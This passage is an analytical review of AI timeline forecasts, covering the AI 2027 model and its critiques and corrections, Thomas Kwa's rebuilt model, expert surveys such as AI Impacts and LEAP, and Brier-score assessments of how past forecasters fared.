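The team also credits brain-based forecasting with a surprisingly good record. But in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and he later moved his date to 2040. The other two forecasts the team praises, Ray Kurzweil's for 2029 and Shane Legg's for 2028, can't be checked yet. They look good mainly because many people now expect similar dates.

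Some models are meant to give a bound on the answer. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the Direct Approach, a model Epoch AI published in 2023. The model estimates how much text a judge would have to read to tell an AI's scientific writing from a scientist's with 90 per cent confidence. Suppose an ideal judge would need 25 pages and a real person needs ten times as much evidence. The AI could then fool a human reader for 250 pages, which is longer than nearly any scientific paper. The model assumes that such an AI would be as good at science as a scientist, and uses the known relationship between computing power and errors in predicting text to estimate how much computing power the AI would need.

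Epoch AI's model estimates the compute needed to train an AI whose writing human judges cannot tell from a scientist's. This is an upper limit on the compute needed for transformative AI, because AI might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly. The model's median date was 2033, with a 10 per cent chance by 2025. But Epoch AI had not measured how slowly human judges detect the difference, and it had to choose how long the AI must fool them. Convergence Analysis varied both inputs and found the date fairly sensitive to them. The limit also fails if an AI can write like a scientist without being able to do the research.

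### How "AI 2027" produced its dates

The model behind *AI 2027* forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extrapolates METR's time horizons, using the stricter measure of 80 per cent success.

With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the calculation starts in spring 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes that takes 4.5 months to double. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, which is a little over 16 doublings away. His colleague Nikola Jurkovic guessed six weeks. If each of Lifland's 16 doublings takes 10 per cent less time than the last, they take about 37 months, until spring 2028. The model then adds some time for making the coder fast and cheap. It also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research along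 the way, which brings the date forward to January 2027. If every doubling takes the same time, the date is September 2028.

The forecasters gave a 45 per cent chance to each of these two patterns and 10 per cent to doublings that take longer and longer. They then ran the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, and the median date was August 2027. The second version, which added separate guesses about the gap between a research benchmark and real work, gave December 2028.

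### The shape of the curve

Varying a model's structure means changing its equations, not just its inputs. Suppose that AI can now do two-hour tasks and that the next doubling will take six months. Reaching 128-hour tasks takes six doublings, and reaching the table's more distant target of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes about 13.3.

| Target | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Each takes the same time | Each takes 10% more time |
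|---|---|---|---|
| 128 hours | 28 months | 36 months | 46 months |
| 20,000 hours | 45 months | 80 months | 153 months |
| Any length, however long | Under 60 months | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The choice of curve moves the date by a year and a half for the nearer target and by nine years for the further one. In the shrinking case, the doublings take 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … months, a sum that never exceeds 60, so on this curve AI reaches any target within five years. A forecaster who chooses it has assumed that the milestone is near, and the threshold hardly matters.

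A computational physicist who writes as titotal made this objection in a critique of the *AI 2027* model in June 2025. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later, shorter doublings finish within 45 months of the start, whatever the starting horizon. Another reader changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 *nanoseconds* and left the other inputs alone. The median forecast moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in 2026.

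The forecasters answered in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They think the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The forecasters give two arguments that AI's time horizon will grow faster than exponentially. The first is that an AI that surpassed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a horizon that only doubles at regular intervals never reaches. The second is that long tasks depend heavily on planning and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another better than the specialised knowledge that short tasks need. The critic doubts the second argument because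 AI has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

The argument from infinite horizons is reasonable, but it implies only that doubling times must eventually shrink, not that they had begun to shrink in 2025 or that 10 per cent is the right figure. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial for tasks of weeks to months, and he found the curve too aggressive for shorter tasks.

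Past data could not settle the matter either. METR had measured 11 models by then, and the critic fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both curves matched the data closely, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

### Backcasts and backtests

A forecaster can also run a model backwards (a backcast) to see whether it reproduces the past. When titotal did this, the formula for AI's effect on research gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing research down. The forecasters believed the tools had helped slightly.

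The forecasters traced the result to a bug. They had put the multiplier at 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Fixing this moved the median nine months later. The corrected curve with shrinking doublings also fitted the old time horizons much better, but the forecasters admit this was partly luck, because they had not run a backcast before publication.

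The forecasters fixed all the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few they found themselves. The corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The forecasters paid each critic 500 dollars and called such corrections normal in a young field. They are right that 30 per cent is still a serious possibility. But corrections alone moved the median by 27 months, so nobody should have relied much on the original date.

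A backtest is stricter than a backcast because it tests the model only on outcomes that were not used to build it. The forecaster fixes the model at some past date, hides everything that happened later, makes a prediction and compares it with the result.

METR's original doubling time of about seven months can be checked against later models. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a 50 per cent time horizon of 40 minutes. Fourteen months later the horizon should have been just under three hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a lower limit of five. The simple extrapolation was evidently too slow, although the change in METR's task set explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

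The same result does little to show which faster curve is right. A curve with a constant doubling time of 3.4 months passes through both points, and so does one whose doubling time starts at 3.9 months and shrinks by 10 per cent with each doubling. The two curves diverge only later, when the tasks may be too long for METR to measure.

### The revised model and the 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of December 2025 that still used time horizons to estimate how capable an AI would have to be to automate coding. The model also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, for discoveries getting harder to make, and for researchers having to wait for experiments. A separate part estimated how quickly AI would acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

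With Lifland's median inputs and shrinking doublings, the new model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2031, five years later than the old model's. About two of those years came from less help from AI before that point, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, one from the need for experiments, and one from various changes to the inputs. The team said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

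The model's structure still affected the forecast a good deal. When Kokotajlo replaced shrinking doubling times with a constant one and kept his other inputs, the forecast date for full automation of coding moved from 2029 to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent pace, the date was 2030.

In August the AI Futures Project added two ways of setting the threshold, one based on revenue and one on "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a gain (uplift minus 1) that doubled every five months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in spring 2028.

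Anyone can vary these inputs. If current uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in METR's follow-up study of developers, the date is spring 2029. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, the date is late 2027. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds only about four months. This improves on the time-horizon method, where forecasters could disagree about the threshold by a factor of a hundred. But estimates of uplift come partly from surveys of AI companies' own staff, who tend to overrate it.

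All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. The team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs. The methods may therefore agree partly because the same opinions shaped all their inputs.

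Lifland and colleagues moved the date to 2027 in November and published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They may be right, but in 2025 they had also expected critics to find errors, and the corrections moved the median by more than two years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought much of it was overdue, since AI companies had already been describing a faster pace.

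### Rebuilding the model from outside

An outsider who rebuilds a model can find errors that its creators overlook and learn which parts of it the result depends on. Thomas Kwa rebuilt the AI Futures Model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He reduced its 33 adjustable inputs to eight and left out time horizons. One input in the original, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, could move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049, and he thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine its value.

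Kwa's main equation gives the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient:

rate of improvement = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

Here *L* is human research labour, *C* is computing power, *S* is the current efficiency of the software, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and each of those tasks gets twice as much labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. As *C* and *S* grow, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve towards 1 without reaching it.

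In the median simulation, AI automates 99 per cent of AI research in 2032. When Kwa also varied the inputs one at a time, the date depended most on β and on how much better AI has to get to automate further tasks. Even when he assumed that moving from 50 to 73 per cent automation requires a 37-fold gain in efficiency, the median stayed before 2036.

This suggests that the AI Futures Project's result did not depend on the details of its elaborate structure, or on each doubling taking less time than the last. But the rebuild was only partly independent. Kwa started from the team's model, spent about 15 hours building his own, and based his inputs on educated guesses, other models and conversations. Both models also assume that better software and more computing power will steadily automate more research.

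Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict a superhuman AI researcher before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Those exceptions include much of what sceptics expect. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that progress will stall, the model's dates apply only to the remaining 60 per cent, and the model provides no evidence about whether 40 per cent is the right estimate.

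He wanted to run a backtest but thought it was probably impossible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The part of these models that produces the fastest progress therefore has the least historical data to test it against. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was one of the first results that could test that part, and the AI Futures Project's model had put the speed-up too low.

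Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasting models to get the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate and economic models do, from institutions independent of the organisations whose futures the models predict. So far, volunteers such as titotal, who checked the code in his spare time, have done much of this work.

### The use of a crude model

The *AI 2027* forecasters never asked anyone to trust their model completely, but they think that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They argue that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive, such as whether to spend years at law school, and that anyone who ignores the question is in effect assuming AGI is far away. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that critics should worry less about the few people who overreact to such forecasts than about the many who do nothing.

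This is a persuasive case for thinking about early dates, but a much weaker one for any particular model. A bad model can be worse than none if its figures make people more confident. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted that Soviet output would overtake American output, and his readers would have been better off without his forecasts. The critic's main complaint about *AI 2027* was similarly that readers saw graphs and simulations attached to a gripping story and could easily have mistaken guesses for findings. The forecasters have since added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

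The stronger defence is that a published model exposes its assumptions. Critics found the faulty multiplier because the forecasters had released their code, and they could not have found the same mistake in a forecast based on intuition. Readers could also see from the model which disagreements matter most, and it led the team to look for measures of uplift, which are easier to interpret than time horizons.

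A crude model can also bound the answer if the forecaster states its conditions. In the two-hour task example, AI reaches 128-hour tasks in 28 to 46 months if each doubling time differs from the previous one by no more than 10 per cent. Someone who expects it to take ten years must expect a much sharper slowdown, and can say what would cause it. This conditional range is more useful than the median of a simulation that mixes several curves in guessed proportions.

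### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike weather forecasts, technology forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict, as Moore's law did by changing what companies built. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the curve Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s predicted the chip industry's progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association adopted it in its official technology roadmap.

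Moore's curve, fitted to the early data, would easily pass a test on chips from the 1990s. But by then firms were planning their research to stay on the curve, so its success partly reflects how well they kept to the plan. That success supports a forecast that the trend will continue while firms can afford to follow it. It gives much less support to any theory about why chips improve, and it can't show what would have happened if Moore had never drawn the curve.

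AI forecasts may work in a similar way through investment. If a model gives an early date, investors may spend more on computing power, and AI may then improve faster. Sarma and colleagues say that models based on computing power increasingly shape investment in AI. They also treat investment as useful evidence about the future, because investors risk their own money. But if investors are acting on the forecasts, a forecaster who cites their spending as independent support is counting the same opinion twice. No one knows how much money the forecasts have attracted.

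Most of the models leave out this feedback. Kwa, for instance, fixes the growth of computing power in advance. Someone running a backtest can partly correct for this by feeding actual spending into the old model, as people did when they updated Davidson's. If the model then gives the right level of ability, its account of what computing power achieves has passed a test, but its forecast of spending, which the forecast could have influenced, remains untested.

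A forecast can also help to prevent what it predicts. If governments slow AI development because they believe the warnings about 2027, the milestone may not arrive that year, and critics may count the forecast as a failure. The AI Futures Project guards against this by assuming no deliberate slowdown, but if one happens, nobody will be able to check its dates. The team could keep the model testable by also predicting what AI can do at given levels of computing power, since those predictions would still apply if development slowed.

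## Weighing expert judgement and past accuracy

Every model in the last section used someone's judgement for some of its inputs. Researchers can also skip the model and ask experts for a date. To use the answer, a reader needs to know who replied, how the surveyors combined the replies into one figure, and how accurate earlier forecasts of this kind have been.

### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

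AI Impacts sent invitations for its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, about 10 per cent, and the surveyors analysed 1,580 replies after removing people they had invited by mistake. In the 2016 survey, the combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so the wait until that date fell from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years passed between the surveys, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion.

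The trend looks less steady over a longer period. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. The date reported in 2024 falls within the same decade, although the earlier survey used a different sample and definition.

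The biggest change, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, is also hard to interpret. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Part of the difference arises because a task that researchers expected within ten years could not move 13 years closer. But ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, and it may have changed researchers' general sense of what was possible more than their view of any particular task.

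With 1,580 replies, random sampling error is small, so a bigger worry is that the people who did not reply may hold different views. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in an *FAQ* that the invitation doesn't mention risk, and that her team pays respondents so that people without strong opinions will also take part. For the 2023 survey, which had a 15 per cent response rate, the team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 per cent as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did. A more representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

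The 2024 sample probably also contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. The effect on the 50 per cent date may be modest. Suppose these researchers are 5 per cent of the sample and should be 15 per cent, and 80 per cent of them expect HLMI by 2042, compared with 48 per cent of everyone else. Correcting their share would raise the proportion who expect HLMI by 2042 only from 50 to 53 per cent. A survey that counts every researcher equally can't settle whether to give these researchers more weight than their numbers justify, because they have seen unreleased models, or less, because they have a financial interest in optimism.

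The answers are also two years old, and AI has changed considerably since. Grace herself sees little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable. She defends the survey as a way to learn what researchers believe, and points out that governments already base policy on guesses about the future, usually without saying so.

### From many answers to one date

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged everyone's probabilities for each calendar year, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent, which need not be a year that any respondent named.

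The surveyors had good reason not to average the years directly. Adamczewski shows that when they asked for the number of years until a 50 per cent chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 but the mean was 1,310, because a few people gave very large numbers. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 years.

Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, but the result still depends on whether the surveyors use the mean or the median. An example with three hypothetical experts shows the difference.

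| Chance of the milestone | Ada | Bo | Cem | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 90% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| By 2060 | 95% | 60% | 13% | 56% | 60% |
| By 2080 | 99% | 95% | 16% | 70% | 95% |

The mean probability for an early date is twice the median because Ada's high answer pulls the mean up. By 2080, Cem's low answer pulls it down. Adamczewski found this pattern throughout the real answers. It was strongest for FAOL, where so many respondents gave probabilities near zero even for distant years that the mean does not reach 80 per cent until 2843.

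Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme answers than the ordinary mean does. If one expert says 1 per cent and another says 10, the ordinary mean is 5.5 per cent and the geometric method gives 3.2 per cent. If the first expert says 0.1 per cent instead, the ordinary mean hardly changes, but the geometric result drops to 1 per cent. The drop is appropriate if the expert means one in a thousand, but not if the expert just means "very unlikely". Adamczewski could not use this method on the survey, because many of the fitted curves came so close to 0 or 100 per cent that a single one would have decided the result.

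He preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was better. He more firmly recommended reporting at least two points on the curve. His own combination of the HLMI and FAOL questions gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Those two points show much more about the state of opinion than a single central year would.

### The LEAP panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, questions the same people repeatedly, so a change in its forecasts is more likely to reflect people changing their minds than a change in who was asked. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, alongside 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. This mix seems well suited to questions about AI's effect on society, but less suited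 to questions about how soon a technical obstacle will be overcome.

A median also hides a lot of doubt. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

In spring 2026 the median year for AGI was 2050 among LEAP's experts and 2047 among its superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group considered 80 per cent likely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts also gave a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039 on the same assumption, or roughly 20 per cent without it. AI Impacts' date of 2042 is not an estimate of the same quantity. It concerns a different milestone, comes from averaged curves and assumes that science continues without major disruption.

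Another question in the same survey comes closer to transformative AI. It used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24 per cent chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11 per cent chance of reaching level 10. That adds up to a 35 per cent chance of a change at least as large as agriculture. The superforecasters' figure was about 32 per cent.

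These probabilities are much higher than the 20 per cent that the experts' other answers imply for AGI by 2039. Some of the difference may come from LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, and some from comparing means with medians, because a few very high answers raise a mean. Panellists may also have interpreted "comparable to agriculture" loosely. Even so, this answer is a better starting point for understanding transformative AI than the AGI dates that newspapers prefer to quote.

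Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, whose earlier forecasts of AI progress had done badly, raised theirs by almost twice as much.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome:

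Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Todd, for instance, gave a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. If that counts as a yes, his score is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86. If he had said 30 per cent, he would have scored 0.49.

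Because the Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance and reports 30 per cent expects to score 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If they report 10 per cent to sound more decisive, they expect a worse score of 0.25.

One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events with a 7 per cent chance should happen about seven times in a hundred. It takes many forecasts to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score reflects both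 calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

Predictions without probabilities are much harder to judge. Benaich's State of AI Report does more than most commentators by publicly grading its own predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. That 48 per cent hit rate would be poor if the predictions were meant as near-certainties and quite good if they were long shots.

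### Predictions from before the language models

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. A forecast of about 20 years is convenient because it is near enough to interest people but too distant for anyone to check soon. Researchers answering the AI Impacts survey have not just been repeating the same number, since their expected wait has fallen from 45 years to 18, although a sceptic might be suspicious that the latest figure is between 15 and 25 years.

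Long-range forecasts of other technologies have a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and judged that fewer than half had arrived as and when predicted, but that about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Computing had long, steady trends for forecasters to extend. Forecasts of what computers will do to society may not be as accurate.

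Forecasters have also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Open Philanthropy's analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the platform had predicted too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. It had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that error was small enough that it could be due to chance. About 70 per cent of the final forecasts were more accurate than a forecast that assumed complete ignorance would have been.

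### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the largest scored comparison of superforecasters and experts on such questions. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts alone, refined them in teams, and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for the most useful explanations (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

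By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
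| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Both scores are very poor, and the superforecasters' score is close to the worst possible score of 1.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So a general tendency to underestimate technology does not explain why they underestimated AI.

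Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but still no more accurate than the trend line. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, anyone who prefers an expert's opinion to a trend when forecasting the next two or three years should have a specific reason.

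The forecasts for later decades show how unsettled such opinions can be. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060. The milestone required one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game. LEAP's superforecasters now give an earlier date for AI that beats top professionals in every office occupation, which is probably a harder milestone. In a follow-up survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, but only a 3 per cent chance that it would do so before 2100, although the longer period can't have the smaller chance. When the numbers are this low, it seems safer to read both answers as "very unlikely" than to use the exact figures in a calculation.

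### Who was too slow in 2025 and 2026

In an October 2026 comparison, Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it, as had Todd himself. As a member of the LEAP panel, he had forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

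"Almost everyone" is a slight exaggeration. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
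| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annual rate | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group's benchmark forecasts were nearly right overall, though one was too high. The group had some help because, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. Still, they expected AI to reach 40 per cent on that test a year before Todd expected it to reach 32. The 2025 benchmarks did not surprise people who already thought AI was advancing quickly.

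They were worse at predicting what would happen outside the tests. They expected the companies to earn about half the revenue they did, and public concern to be three times as high as it was. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it, which gave that forecast a Brier score of 0.49.

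*AI 2027* is among the more accurate forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded progress in 2025 at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and Todd cites a later range of 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario covers 33 months from its publication to the end of 2027. At 65 per cent of its pace, its final events would happen around the end of June 2029, and at 90 per cent they would happen in spring 2028. These dates assume the ratio stays constant, but the later part of the scenario depends on a rapid acceleration that the grades barely cover. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

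Naam, by contrast, argues that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of the research tasks that AI can do reliably inside companies, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. His figures are for real work at an 80 per cent success rate, while the favourable grades rest mostly on benchmarks and business results. The scenario could easily have been nearly right about benchmarks and business results but have predicted much too fast progress towards reliable help with research.

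### The mathematics that researchers expected in 2054

The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 also asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the combined answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The announcement came less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the forecast date. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

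Researchers who give 2054 as their median date think the event has an even chance of happening before then. To score them properly, we would need the probability they gave to 2026, which was presumably very small.

LEAP's panellists came closer. Murphy and colleagues report that in August and September 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The question was easier, since help from AI was enough, and the panellists answered just after AI's gold-medal result at the Olympiad. The median forecast scores 0.16, but this overstates the panel's accuracy, because someone who gave 60 per cent to the next 15 years might have given 2 per cent to the next one.

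Todd's explanation of his 7 per cent is more instructive than the score. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. This worry about construct validity was reasonable, but on this occasion it was wrong.

### Forecasts that were too bold

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that within five years computers would read scans better than radiologists and that the profession would disappear. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26 per cent over the coming decades.

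In a June 2026 interview, Hinton gave two reasons for his mistaken prediction about radiologists. As AI made reading scans faster and cheaper, hospitals ordered more of them. He had also based his picture of the job on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients. Hinton was partly right about what AI would do, since regulators have now approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. He was wrong about demand for scans and about what radiologists do, and an AI researcher has no special expertise in either subject.

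Other famous forecasts have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Of the five settled by September, only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The misses include Hinton's, Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. But the predictions were chosen for being the "loudest", so one hit in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

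Todd judges AI company leaders much more favourably. He says what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, so a reader who allowed for that delay would have done well. The two assessments are compatible, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. That rule suits someone deciding whether to sign a one-year contract. But a year's delay matters much less to someone estimating when AI will transform society than a forecast like Hinton's, in which the expected change to the profession did not happen at all.

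### When ten misses are one error

Underestimates on a long list are seldom independent, so the list is weaker evidence of forecaster bias than its length suggests. Todd gives one reason for several of his misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and he underestimated progress on several tests at once.

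The strength of the 2022 tournament's evidence in favour of the experts depends heavily on whether the four AI outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities gives a chance of all four of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts. The likelihood ratio in the experts' favour would be 65, enough to make nearly anyone trust them over superforecasters on AI. If instead one cause, such as a general jump in the ability of language models, determined all four, the chance of the whole set would equal that of its least likely member. That is 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for the experts, a ratio of less than 4. The true ratio must lie between these two, probably nearer the lower one, since three of the four tests measured mathematics or reading in the same generation of models.

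If *n* errors all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent errors. Ten errors with a correlation of 0.5, for example, count as about 1.8 independent ones. An error on an unrelated subject, such as revenue, adds more information than an error on another mathematics benchmark, which barely raises that number.

### From a record to a date

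Correcting long forecasts by the same factor as short ones can change them too much, because long forecasts may also depend on things the short ones did not test. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects AI to transform society in 2040, allowing four years for AI to become capable enough and ten for companies and governments to change how they work. If AI has been improving on benchmarks twice as fast as the forecaster assumed, that is evidence only about the first four years. Halving those four years moves the forecast to 2038, whereas halving the whole 14-year wait would move it to 2033.

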